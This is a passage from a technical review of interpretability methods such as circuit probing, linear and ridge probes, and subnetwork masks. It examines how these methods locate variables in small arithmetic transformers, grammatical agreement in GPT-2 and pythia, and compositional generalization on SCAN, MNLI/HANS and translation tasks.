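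As a check, Lepori and colleagues looked for b², which does not appear in a² + b. By the end of training, circuit probing scored 54.9 per cent, with chance again about 50. Linear and nonlinear probes scored 100 per cent. These figures hardly changed during training.

The probes succeeded because the network needs b itself, and b determines b². The network's activations have 128 dimensions, so the 113 values of b can produce linearly independent patterns. If they do, a linear classifier can assign them any labels, and it can therefore learn a lookup table in which 2 and 111 both map to 4. A probe can decode a² in the same way early in training, when the network represents a but may not yet have squared it.

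A mask can't learn such a table because it can only delete neurons. It can bring the outputs for 2 and 111 together only if some neurons already respond to both in the same way. Circuit probing's stricter test may also explain part of the gap between the methods, since it stores only one example per value, while the linear probe trains on many. To check whether the loss alone explained the difference, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe with the same loss and tested it in the same way. This probe performed poorly and, in this experiment, didn't distinguish a² from b².

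Early training also serves as a rough random-weight control. If the search could produce a circuit for a² from arbitrary weights, it should have succeeded from the beginning, but the accuracy rose only as the network learned. This is better evidence that training created the structure than the subnetwork test gave for Inside and Contact, where masks worked about as well on untrained networks.

Ablation gave a misleading result for b². Removing the supposed circuit for b² destroyed the model's performance, just as removing the circuit for a² did. Lepori and colleagues say this isn't a problem, because probing accuracy had already shown that the neurons don't compute b², so the effect of removing them was hard to predict. By their reasoning, we should interpret an ablation only if the neurons have first passed the probing test.

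The false alarm probably occurs because the network needs b and has neurons that encode it. These neurons group all the examples with b = 2 and, separately, all those with b = 111. This lowers the loss, even though the two groups stay apart, because each example has more neighbours with its own label close by. Minimizing the loss therefore favours keeping these neurons. Knowing a alone or b alone doesn't help predict a + b in this way, which may be why the search for a + b found nothing.

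Like circuit probing, causal abstraction analysis showed that a² became steadily more important and b² never mattered. With amnesic probing, however, erasing a² brought accuracy on new pairs close to zero at every stage, and erasing b² also lowered it throughout, though less by the end. Both squares can be read from the identity of the inputs, so erasing either one destroys information about a or b that the network needs.

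### The limits of the method

Researchers can use circuit probing to choose between hypotheses about the intermediate variable, but they have to come up with the hypotheses themselves. A researcher who had searched the subtraction network only for a + b and a − b would have learned that it doesn't factorize, but not what it does instead.

A failed search is also weak evidence that a network doesn't compute something. Lepori and colleagues say that circuit probing can provide positive evidence of a computation but can't yet show that a real-world system definitely lacks it. They warn against using it alone to check such systems for social bias. For example, a hiring model might still use applicants' gender even if a search found no circuit that represents it.

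A search could miss a real variable for several reasons. The network might compute it jointly in several blocks, while the search covers one at a time. Lepori and colleagues suspect that redundant circuits explain why they found no circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT2-Medium. The neurons might also mix the variable with others, so that no selection of whole neurons isolates it. Finally, the search uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two outputs and ignores their lengths. If a block represented "many" with a longer vector than "few" but in the same direction, the search would not detect the difference.

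Finally, circuit probing can remove a variable but can't replace its value. It would be more informative to change "singular" to "plural" inside a model and see whether "is" becomes "are", as causal abstraction analysis does. But a block adds one vector to the residual stream, and Lepori and colleagues say nobody knows how the circuits inside a block combine to produce it. Without knowing that, one can't replace the part of the vector that belongs to one variable. They leave this to future work.

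### Later tests and rivals

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies circuit probing and shows why the ablation step matters. Goel, Das and Chopra trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to spare one of two groups. The model chose the group that people preferred 77 per cent of the time. The researchers used the model's choices to work out how much weight it gives each type of character, such as a child or a criminal. They then labelled each dilemma by which group had the higher total weight and searched for neurons that represent this label.

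The search kept 45 of the 256 neurons in the second layer's MLP block, and the nearest-neighbour test reached 95 per cent. But removing the 45 neurons lowered the model's agreement with the labels only from 92.1 to 90.9 per cent. Always choosing the more common label would give 77.7 per cent agreement, so removing the circuit eliminated about 8 per cent of the model's advantage over that baseline. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

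Goel and colleagues describe circuit probing as a way to find subnetworks that "causally implement the final moral scores", but their results support a much weaker claim. The 45 neurons carry the label almost perfectly, but the model barely depends on them, so most of what it needs must come from elsewhere. A circuit can therefore have the same weakness as an ordinary probe, since a block may produce a variable that the rest of the model hardly uses. The search was also meant to find how the model reaches its decision, but the label agrees with the model's final answer 92 per cent of the time, so the search may instead have found neurons that carry the decision.

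Other researchers have tried to repair linear probes instead. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, argue that probes often go wrong because of how researchers fit them. An unregularized probe, which has no penalty on large weights, gives each independent direction in the signals the weight

w = covariance with the variable / variance along the direction

Suppose a direction the network uses has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the variable, so its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. A direction the network ignores might have variance 0.0001 and, by accident, covariance 0.001. Its weight is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, so it dominates the probe. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, which adds a constant to each denominator. If the constant is 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points mostly along the direction the network uses.

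Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of famous people in the language model Llama-2-7B. They took a prompt about someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced the signal along the probe's direction with its value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. They compared the probes with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a form of causal abstraction analysis that trains a direction so that such replacements change the model's output as intended. Lepori and colleagues used a variant of DAS in their arithmetic experiments.

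| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Directions that were better for reading the year were worse for changing the model's answer. The unregularized probe's error of 13.7 equals the error without any transplant. In a small transformer whose correct behaviour Emneby and colleagues could calculate exactly, the unregularized probe was almost at right angles to the DAS solution (89.8 degrees), while the ridge probe was 28.9 degrees away.

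Their ridge probe had an advantage, however, because they chose its penalty strength based on the transplant results and fitted and tested it on the same prompts. Choosing the penalty this way makes the probe partly a causal method, and like DAS it requires knowing what the model should output after the change.

These findings matter for the comparison with circuit probing because Lepori and colleagues mention no regularization penalty for their linear probes. A penalty might have made those probes more faithful, but it probably wouldn't have solved the problem with b². The network uses the directions that carry b, so a regularized probe could still build its lookup table from them. Only a test that changes the signal and checks the network's answer would show that b² plays no part.

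*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a probe that separates true statements from false ones. It split the probe into features, using a network that re-expresses a model's signals as many simpler components, and removed selected features. Removing features chosen partly for their activity flipped the model's behaviour 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe's direction.

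Researchers have also begun to compare methods for locating variables on a common benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which each entry specifies a place in a language model and a function that re-expresses the signals there in terms of a concept. The organizers change the concept's value and measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Entries that used nonlinear functions did substantially better than earlier ones. Because nonlinear functions are more flexible, they can also more easily create the effect themselves, which is a reason to run them on untrained models too. Circuit probing doesn't currently fit this format, because it finds neurons to remove but offers no way to give the variable a new value.

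## Ablating probed circuits: shared variables, separate variables and grammar

If a network reuses its parts, removing the weights for a variable that two tasks share should make it fail at both. Removing the weights for a variable that only one task needs should not affect the other task. Lepori and colleagues tested both predictions with circuit probing, first on arithmetic and then on grammar in GPT-2.

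### Two tasks with one variable in common

They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences made of a task symbol, three numbers a, b and c from 0 to 112, and a separator. Task 1 depends on a mod 29 and b mod 31, and task 2 depends on a mod 29 and c mod 23. If a is 40, b is 50 and c is 60, the relevant remainders are 11 and 19 for task 1, and 11 and 14 for task 2. The unused number, c in task 1 and b in task 2, is random.

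Circuit probing found each task's two variables in the attention block but did not find the irrelevant one. Linear probes gave the same result, but nonlinear probes could also read the irrelevant variable. As with the squares, the circuits' high accuracy means that they do more than pass on which number they received. For a mod 29, passing on the number would classify only about a quarter of cases correctly. In causal abstraction analysis, transplants changed the answer as predicted 93 to 94 per cent of the time, so the intact model must have solved most problems in both tasks.

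Before removing any weights, Lepori and colleagues compared the circuits for b mod 31 and c mod 23. An attention block has two main grids of weights. The input grid determines which positions each head attends to and what it copies from them, and the output grid mixes the heads' results into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. The two circuits were mostly distinct in the input grid but almost identical in the output grid, so the researchers removed circuit weights only from the input grid.

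The table shows accuracy after this removal and after amnesic probing:

| Variable | Found using | Circuit removed: task 1 | Circuit removed: task 2 | Amnesic probing: task 1 | Amnesic probing: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 29 (both tasks) | Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| a mod 29 (both tasks) | Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| b mod 31 (task 1 only) | Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
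| c mod 23 (task 2 only) | Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Accuracies of 3 to 5 per cent are about what chance would give. A model with the correct value of a mod 29 but a random value of b mod 31 would be right about once in 31 times, or 3 per cent, if each value of b mod 31 led to a different answer.

### How modular the two-task network is

The results for a mod 29 are good evidence of reuse, because removing the weights selected by a mask trained only on task 1 also destroyed performance on task 2, and vice versa. However, those weights might have been reading the number a rather than computing its remainder. A third task that needed a but not a mod 29 would help distinguish these possibilities.

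The evidence for separate parts is weaker. The results form a double dissociation, so one task being more fragile can't explain them. But if the intact model was nearly perfect, removing the circuit for b mod 31 reduced task 2's accuracy by more than two-thirds, and removing the circuit for c mod 23 reduced task 1's by about half. Removing a fully separate part would have barely affected the other task. Deleting the same number of random weights might have done similar damage to the other task, but Lepori and colleagues ran random deletions only in their language experiments.

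Leaving the output grid intact also limits the claim. Since the two circuits used almost the same output weights, removing those weights would presumably have harmed both tasks. The network therefore seems to read b and c through largely separate weights and pass on the results through shared ones.

Even in the input grid, the circuits may be separate simply because b and c sit at different positions in the sequence, so the model has to read them from different places. One of its four heads contained most of the circuit for b mod 31 and another most of the circuit for c mod 23, although both circuits extended into other heads. The shared variable always comes from the same position. This fits the pattern in the networks that learned addition twice, where sharing followed the location of the inputs more closely than the similarity of the operations. A harder test of reuse would require b mod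 31 in one task and c mod 31 in the other, so that the same operation applies to numbers at different positions.

Amnesic probing reduced accuracy on both tasks to chance in every case. Lepori and colleagues take this as a failure to detect the network's structure, but amnesic probing also tests something different. It edits the residual stream after the block has written to it, and two circuits with separate input weights can still write in the same directions. The shared output weights make this likely here. As in the subtraction network, the erasure may also remove much of the signal, here up to 30 of its 128 dimensions for a variable with 31 values.

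### Grammatical number in GPT2-Small

For the language experiments, Lepori and colleagues used GPT2-Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers, numbered from 0. They gave it the beginning of a sentence and searched for the neurons that compute whether the noun that controls the next word is singular or plural. That noun is the subject in subject-verb agreement, and the noun that a word such as "themselves" refers to in reflexive agreement.

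Each sentence in the search contained one distractor, a noun that doesn't control the next word. For example, "the authors behind the assistants" should continue with "are", and "the consultants that the parents loved doubted" should continue with "themselves". The researchers searched every attention and MLP block separately, using 2,000 sentence beginnings, and recorded the block's output at the last word. They then removed the circuit and tested the model on new sentences.

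The model passed a subject-verb test if it gave "are" a higher score than "is" after a plural subject, or the reverse after a singular one. For reflexives, Lepori and colleagues compared "themselves" with "himself" and then with "herself". The model was more accurate with the masculine pronoun, which they attribute to gender bias.

To check that they weren't just breaking the model, they also removed five random sets of neurons. Each set had as many neurons as the circuit and came from the neurons outside it. The results were as follows:

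| Model | Variable | Block where removal did the most damage | Effect of removing random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | Number of the subject | Attention, layer 6 | No harm |
| GPT2-Small | Number of the reflexive's noun | Attention, layer 6 | No harm |
| GPT2-Medium | Number of the subject | No clear location | |
| GPT2-Medium | Number of the reflexive's noun | Attention, layer 7 | No harm |

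In GPT2-Small, removing the layer-6 circuit substantially lowered accuracy on both kinds of agreement. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model's 15 likeliest next words included "were", "are" and "have". Without the circuit, "are" and "have" dropped out, and "was" and "is" ranked above "were". After "The book from the executives", "were" and "are" replaced "was" and "is". The other predictions were similar in kind to those before, so the model could still produce plausible text. In both examples, the predicted verbs now tended to agree with the nearer noun instead of the subject. The circuit may therefore help the model match verbs to their subjects when there is a distractor, though two sentences are weak evidence.

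Lepori and colleagues also use the probing results to argue for layer 6. An MLP block processes each word separately, so it can group sentences by the subject's number only if attention has already brought that information to the last word. In GPT2-Small, the probing accuracy of MLP blocks rose after layer 6. But linear probes could decode the number almost perfectly from early layers onwards, so some information about it must have reached the last word much earlier. The ablation results are better evidence for the location.

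The random sets don't show whether mask training would select important neurons regardless of the labels. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) controls for a similar problem by keeping the agreement sentences but replacing the target words with arbitrary ones, on the reasoning that a specific intervention shouldn't work on these. For circuit probing, one could train masks on shuffled singular and plural labels and ablate the neurons they keep. The false alarm for b² in the grokking experiment is a reason to run this control.

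### One source of number, two kinds of agreement

A model has to work out which nouns are plural before it can make a verb agree with its subject. To find where GPT-2 does this, Lepori and colleagues ran circuit probing on the distractor noun instead of the subject. In "the farmer near the parents", for example, they searched for neurons that compute whether "parents" is singular or plural. They then removed those neurons and tested whether the verb still agreed with "farmer".

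Accuracy fell nearly to chance. The most important neurons were in the MLP of layer 0 in GPT2-Small and in the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 in GPT2-Medium. Ablating random sets of neurons did little damage in GPT2-Small, and in GPT2-Medium it did less damage in layer 1 than in layer 0. The model seems to use the same early neurons to find a noun's number whether or not the noun is the subject, since removing neurons found for one noun impaired the model's handling of another. Both this reuse and the evidence for it resemble the arithmetic network's reuse of a mod 29.

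The later circuits for subject-verb and reflexive agreement overlapped very little, even though both were in the attention block of layer 6. This surprised Lepori and colleagues. Heads 0, 3 and 7 seemed the most important for both, so the circuits mostly used different neurons in the same heads.

Larger models seem to share more units between types of agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT2-XL. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1 per cent of units in the residual stream whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Subject-verb, reflexive and determiner-noun agreement ("these books") shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other phenomena.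 Removing a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop varied by model, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

Both findings can be right. Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied the residual stream, where separate circuits can write to the same units, as the two arithmetic circuits probably did. The units in their study also respond to whether a sentence is grammatical, whereas circuit probing tests for whether a noun is singular or plural before the model has produced the verb. The low overlap in GPT2-Small is weak evidence of separate mechanisms unless we know how much two masks for the *same* kind of agreement would overlap.

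### A new sentence structure

Lepori and colleagues also tested the layer-6 circuits on sentences with two distractors, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives", although the search had used only sentences with one. Removing the circuits substantially lowered accuracy on the longer sentences too, for both kinds of agreement, but removing random sets did not.

If GPT2-Small had learned a separate circuit for each sentence pattern, removing the one for shorter sentences should not have impaired performance on longer ones. The result is evidence that one circuit serves both. But both shorter and longer sentences are built from prepositional phrases and relative clauses. In Lepori and colleagues' subject-verb examples, the subject is also always the second word, so a circuit could use the same shortcut as in the BERT-Small puzzles.

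Reflexives make this shortcut harder to use. After "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt", the pronoun refers to the fifth word, but after "the mechanic knew the banker said the farmer embarrassed", it refers to the eighth. The pronoun doesn't always refer to the nearest noun either. After "the consultants that the parents loved doubted", it refers to the consultants.

A circuit that serves several sentence structures can still rely on imperfect rules to choose the noun. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models struggle with agreement in complex structures that people also find difficult. It suggests that the models may follow specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule.

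Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, ran a more demanding version of the test on pythia-1b, a model with 16 layers. Using only sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", they assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They measured how strongly the model prefers the right verb by the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. From this they calculated two scores:

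necessity = (G − G after replacing the circuit's signals with their averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping in signals from the opposite sentence) / (G − G for the opposite sentence)

Here the opposite sentence has a singular subject instead of a plural one, or the reverse, and both gaps compare the same two verbs. Averaging the circuit's signals reduced the intact gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the necessity was 2.72/3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping the signals moved the gap to −2.29. A complete reversal would have moved it to −3.48, so the sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent.

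| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The sufficiency scores provide evidence that removal can't, because swapping the signals made the model prefer the wrong verb in each structure. However, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues also chose some of its neurons by hand and acknowledge that it is not the model's complete mechanism for agreement.

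### Middle layers or late ones

Lepori and colleagues regard layer 6 as consistent with earlier findings that language models represent grammatical relations in their middle layers. Most evidence since then points to later layers.

In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that a single head in layer 13 carries most of the subject's number to the last word. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, replaced the outputs of single heads in GPT2-Small with their outputs on changed prompts, and found the largest effect in layer 11, the last layer. Africa's result is weak evidence about the sentences that Lepori and colleagues used, because the prompts had no distractors and contrasted "Alice" with "Alice and Bob", and the model was right only 63 per cent of the time on the basic version of the task.

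In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six language models, including both GPT-2 models. He looked for directions in the residual stream along which activations vary a lot between sentences and strongly affect the choice of verb. In every model, one direction was enough to control agreement. Reversing the signal along it raised the probability of "are" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.06 to 0.75.

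| Source | Model | What the researchers changed | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | GPT2-Small | Neurons in one block | 7th of 12 layers |
| Africa | GPT2-Small | Output of one head | 12th of 12 layers |
| Schiffman | GPT2-Small | Residual stream | After the 11th of 12 layers |
| Schiffman | GPT2-Medium | Residual stream | After the 22nd of 24 layers |
| Yao and colleagues | pythia-1b | Output of one head | 14th of 16 layers |

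Schiffman's results don't necessarily contradict those of Lepori and colleagues. A change to the residual stream near the end affects everything that earlier blocks have contributed, and few later blocks remain to compensate. So the best place to change the answer can be well after attention has moved the subject's number to the last word. The head in pythia-1b is harder to reconcile with a middle-layer account, because Yao and colleagues tested the step that moves the number. But pythia-1b is a different model, and it may move the number later than GPT2-Small does.

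The same reasoning may explain why circuit probing found no subject-verb circuit in GPT2-Medium, where removing circuits caused only small drops, at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18. If several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly, as Lepori and colleagues suspect, removing a circuit from one would leave the others' contributions in the residual stream. Schiffman intervened on the stream itself, which worked well in GPT2-Medium. He measured agreement by the probability that the model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, where 0.5 is chance. This was 0.93 in the intact model, 0.22 after he removed the direction and 0.02 after he reversed it.

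The model therefore clearly has a signal for the subject's number, and the failed search reflects a limit of searching one block at a time. Whether redundancy is the reason is untested. Removing the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together could test this. A drop much larger than the sum of the two separate drops would suggest that each circuit had been compensating for the other.

A circuit's location can also change during training. Yao and colleagues found that pythia-1b had learned agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when two heads in layer 15 contributed most. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, although accuracy had barely changed. In all ten training runs they studied of a smaller model, pythia-410m, the set of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. A circuit's layer may therefore depend on the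 training run and on when researchers examine the model, even if every version gets the grammar right.

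## Whether a subnetwork found on some combinations works on others

Removing the agreement circuits from GPT2-Small also worsened the model's performance on a sentence structure that researchers had not used to find the circuits. Researchers can test generalization more directly by running a subnetwork on its own. They train a mask on some combinations of familiar parts, then test the resulting subnetwork on other combinations that follow the same rules.

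Suppose a network turns the command "walk twice" into the moves WALK WALK, and can also carry out "jump" and "jump twice". If one set of its weights translates "jump" into JUMP and another handles "twice", a mask trained on "jump" and "walk twice" has to keep both sets. The subnetwork should then carry out "jump twice", even though the mask wasn't trained on that command. If the network instead has special weights for "jump twice", the penalty on mask size should remove them, because they aren't needed for the mask's training examples, and the subnetwork should fail on "jump twice".

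### Masks trained on part of SCAN

Csordás and colleagues ran this test on SCAN, a dataset of such commands with 13 input words and 6 output symbols. SCAN comes divided into training and test sets in several ways:

- In the simple split, both sets contain the same kinds of command.
- In the length split, the test examples are longer than the training examples.
- In the "add primitive" splits, the training set contains one command, such as "jump", only on its own, and the test set combines it with other words.

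Ordinary networks do badly on the test sets of the length and "add primitive" splits. Csordás and colleagues considered two explanations. A network might learn the right procedure for "twice" but fail to treat "jump" like "walk" because it saw "jump" only on its own in training. Or it might learn only patterns that determine when to output each move, rather than any such procedure.

They therefore trained an LSTM and a small transformer on the simple split, which includes "jump" in combinations, so a lack of examples could not be the only reason for a later failure. Then they froze the weights and trained a separate mask on each split's training set, leaving the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, unmasked.

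Both networks lost much of their accuracy on the held-out commands, whereas masks trained on the whole problem reduced accuracy far less. The subnetworks still did better than networks trained from scratch on only one split's training set, so they kept some of what the base models had learned from the full data. How much they kept is unclear, because the paper calls this improvement "marginal" in one sentence and significant in another.

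The clearest sign of what the masks removed was in the LSTM's output layer, where the mask trained on the "add jump" split deleted almost half of the weights leading to the JUMP output. Csordás and colleagues infer that the network had learned to detect various situations that call for JUMP and that its last layer combined them. They suggest that a general solution would instead manipulate variables, for example by storing whichever verb the command contains and applying "twice" to it.

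### Easy and hard mathematics problems

Csordás and colleagues then ran a similar test on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains 56 kinds of school-level problems written as text. They chose five: adding or subtracting, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting numbers, and collecting the terms of a polynomial. One differentiation problem is to find the derivative of 30595j⁴ + 254j³ + 1559873, which is 122380j³ + 762j².

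For each of five kinds of problem, Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer on easy, medium and hard examples together. They froze its weights, trained a mask on the easy examples, and tested the resulting subnetwork on the hard ones. For all five kinds, the subnetwork was less accurate on the hard examples than both the full network and a subnetwork whose mask was trained on every level. Because the same rules govern all three levels, they concluded that the networks used some weights only for the hard examples.

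The size of the drop is difficult to interpret. The hard sets also contain some easy problems, so a subnetwork that failed every hard problem would still score above zero. The same rule can also require more work on harder problems. Sorting five numbers takes more comparisons than sorting two, so a mask trained on short lists might delete weights that a general sorting procedure uses only for longer lists. The length split of SCAN has the same weakness.

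### The dispute over combination-specific weights

Csordás and colleagues argue that each split's training set contains enough information to determine all the rules. A network that used reusable rules would therefore need the same weights for both the training and test sets, and the mask would keep them. Since masking removed weights that the test set needed, they conclude that the networks have combination-specific weights and that the networks' solution is probably closer to pattern recognition than to rules.

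Lepori and colleagues object that this experiment did not look for a compositional subroutine. Csordás and colleagues trained each mask on a set of whole commands, not on a single operation such as "repeat", which turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Their masks were therefore not designed to isolate a "repeat" subnetwork, even if the network contained one. Lepori and colleagues present their own work, which trains a mask for Inside or Contact, as filling this gap.

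A "repeat" mask would be harder to train than an Inside mask, because any command containing "twice" also requires the network to translate the verb. One could train one mask on single verbs and another on the same verbs with "twice", then examine the weights that only the second mask keeps. Mondorf and colleagues did isolate a circuit for repeating a sequence in their string-editing experiments, but they had trained their network on that operation directly.

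A "repeat" subnetwork would not refute Csordás and colleagues, however, because the network might use it for "walk twice" and "run twice" but have special weights for "jump twice". To find out, one would train the "repeat" mask on commands that don't contain "jump" and then test it on "jump twice". Lepori and colleagues ran no such test on Inside and Contact. Their test puzzles use only kinds of image that appeared in the base model's training, and their paper leaves open how structural compositionality relates to compositional generalization.

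### When the penalty removes weights that a rule needs

Concluding that a network uses combination-specific weights assumes that the mask keeps every weight a general rule uses. But the search keeps a weight only if its benefit on the mask's training examples outweighs the penalty for keeping it. Csordás and colleagues found a case where the assumption failed. With full-size word embeddings, their SCAN networks had many interchangeable ways of passing a word's identity to the hidden layer, and the final masks deleted that layer's input weights altogether.

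As a simplified example, suppose any one of ten weights is enough to carry a signal, and the mask keeps each with probability 0.3. During training, at least one is present 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so the network works well. But the final mask keeps only weights with a probability above one half, so it deletes all ten. Csordás and colleagues avoided the problem by shrinking the embeddings to 16 numbers per word, but similar redundancy could exist elsewhere in a network.

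The JUMP result also has another possible explanation. An LSTM's hidden state changes at every step, so the units that signal "jump" at the first move may differ from those that signal it at the second. In the "add jump" training set, JUMP occurs only as the first move. Connections from units that matter later never improve the mask's score, so the penalty removes them. WALK keeps its connections because "walk" appears in many positions. Masking could remove JUMP weights in this way even from a network with a general procedure for "twice". Such a network would still use different weights for the same move in different positions, which supports the claim about combination-specific weights but not the stronger claim that the network has no rules.

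Csordás and colleagues made two checks relevant to this problem. They chose the penalty so that it does little harm when the mask's training data cover the full task. They also masked only about half of a network's layers. In most cases, including a transformer trained on SCAN, accuracy dropped only a little, so the masked layers still produced signals that the unmasked layers could use. This is evidence that masking had not created a new way of doing the task, but the penalty could still have deleted weights that matter only for the held-out commands.

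A better control would start with a network known to follow the rules. Mondorf and colleagues checked their masks on transformers compiled from known programs, and the same check could use a program that solves SCAN. If a mask trained on the "add jump" split also made the compiled network fail, the masking procedure would explain at least part of the original result.

### Subnetworks of one model that generalize differently

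In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) give more direct evidence that small subnetworks can fail where the full model succeeds. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on MNLI with a crude rule, such as answering yes when the sentences share many words. Another dataset, HANS, contains sentence pairs for which such rules give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor".

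Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned model and trained 12 masks over its attention heads and MLP blocks, each with a different random seed. Each mask removed half of these parts, replacing each removed part's output with its average. The researchers trained the masks only on MNLI, so HANS served as the held-out combinations.

All 12 subnetworks came within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but they differed widely on HANS. The table shows results for two of them on two kinds of HANS sentence. In an example of the second kind, the correct answer is that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The actor ran".

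| Model | Subject and object swapped | Clause taken from an "if" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

The full model classified most of the swapped sentences correctly, so the subnetworks' failures on them don't show that the model couldn't generalize. The masks had removed parts that contributed little to accuracy on MNLI. With 70 per cent of the parts removed, nearly every subnetwork failed on almost every kind of HANS sentence, although accuracy on MNLI stayed at 74 to 76 per cent. Accuracy on HANS fell fairly smoothly as the masks removed more parts, and no subnetwork with more than 30 per cent of the parts removed generalized as well as the full model.

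The same thing could have happened to the SCAN networks. Plotting accuracy on the held-out commands against mask size would help check this. If held-out accuracy fell steadily as the mask shrank, while accuracy on the commands used to train the mask stayed about the same, the estimate of how much machinery is combination-specific would depend heavily on the chosen penalty.

Bhaskar and colleagues also asked whether BERT contains several separate solutions, only some of which generalize. Researchers have used competition between such subnetworks to explain grokking. On this account, the subnetworks should share few parts, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model should shrink when the model starts to generalize.

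Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in every subnetwork, even the sparsest. Twelve random selections of 30 per cent of the heads would have about 0.00008 heads in common on average. Four of the nine attend to words that appear in both sentences, as a crude word-matching rule would require. The smallest subnetwork that matched the model on HANS grew as generalization improved.

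Removing just three of these heads cut BERT's accuracy on the swapped sentences from 86.7 to 3.6 per cent, while its accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.3 to 80.4 per cent. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes by adding heads that build on the output of the simple ones.

This complicates the interpretation of the SCAN result, because weights that only some inputs need are not necessarily specific to one combination. A head that checks word order would be unnecessary for most of MNLI but would help with every swapped sentence. One could check this in SCAN by restoring the deleted weights in groups. A group that repaired only "jump twice" would be specific to that combination, while a group that repaired many commands would look more like part of a rule.

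### Better subnetworks inside biased models

The masks described so far were trained on familiar cases and failed on new ones. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, asked whether a network that generalizes badly might contain a subnetwork that generalizes well. They used images of handwritten digits whose colours were correlated with the digits, so a network could learn to rely on colour instead of shape. They trained a mask on data distributed like the test set, where relying on colour no longer worked, and found a subnetwork that recognised the digits much better than the full network did.

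Zhang and colleagues proposed that a full network contains a subnetwork that can generalize better than the whole. Their method, Modular Risk Minimization, trains the full network, searches for a subnetwork, resets its weights to their starting values and trains it again. Because retraining changes the weights, this method doesn't measure what the original network could already do. Searching with frozen weights does measure that, but it relies on examples like those in the test set. Modular Risk Minimization can avoid relying on such examples by learning the mask from the available training data. Zhang and colleagues call the version that uses information about the test data an "oracle".

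Removing weights helped in these experiments but hurt in BERT, perhaps because the shortcut relates differently to the better solution in each case. A network can probably recognise a 7 without using its colour, so a mask can remove the colour signal and leave the rest working. In BERT, the heads that handle swapped sentences depend on the word-matching heads, so removing the shortcut also breaks the better solution. The masks were also trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues' search favoured subnetworks that ignored colour, while Bhaskar and colleagues' search did not favour subnetworks that succeeded on HANS.

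### Searching for a subnetwork that generalizes compositionally

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, extended this search to new combinations of grammatical parts. They trained one transformer from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese and another to convert English sentences into logical formulas (semantic parsing). Training from scratch mattered because a pretrained model would already have seen the sentence structures they wanted to hold out.

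In the 80,000 training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". Kumon and Yanaka then tested sentences in which such phrases modified an indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected output exactly.

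They used subnetwork probing, the method of Cao and colleagues, to train a separate mask for each pattern. The masks learned from one part of the new sentences, and Kumon and Yanaka tested the subnetworks on the other part. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

| Task and model | Familiar structures | Phrase on indirect object | Phrase on subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, full model | 99.9% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
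| Translation, indirect-object subnetwork | 99.8% | 91.4% | |
| Translation, subject subnetwork | 96.5% | | 57.0% |
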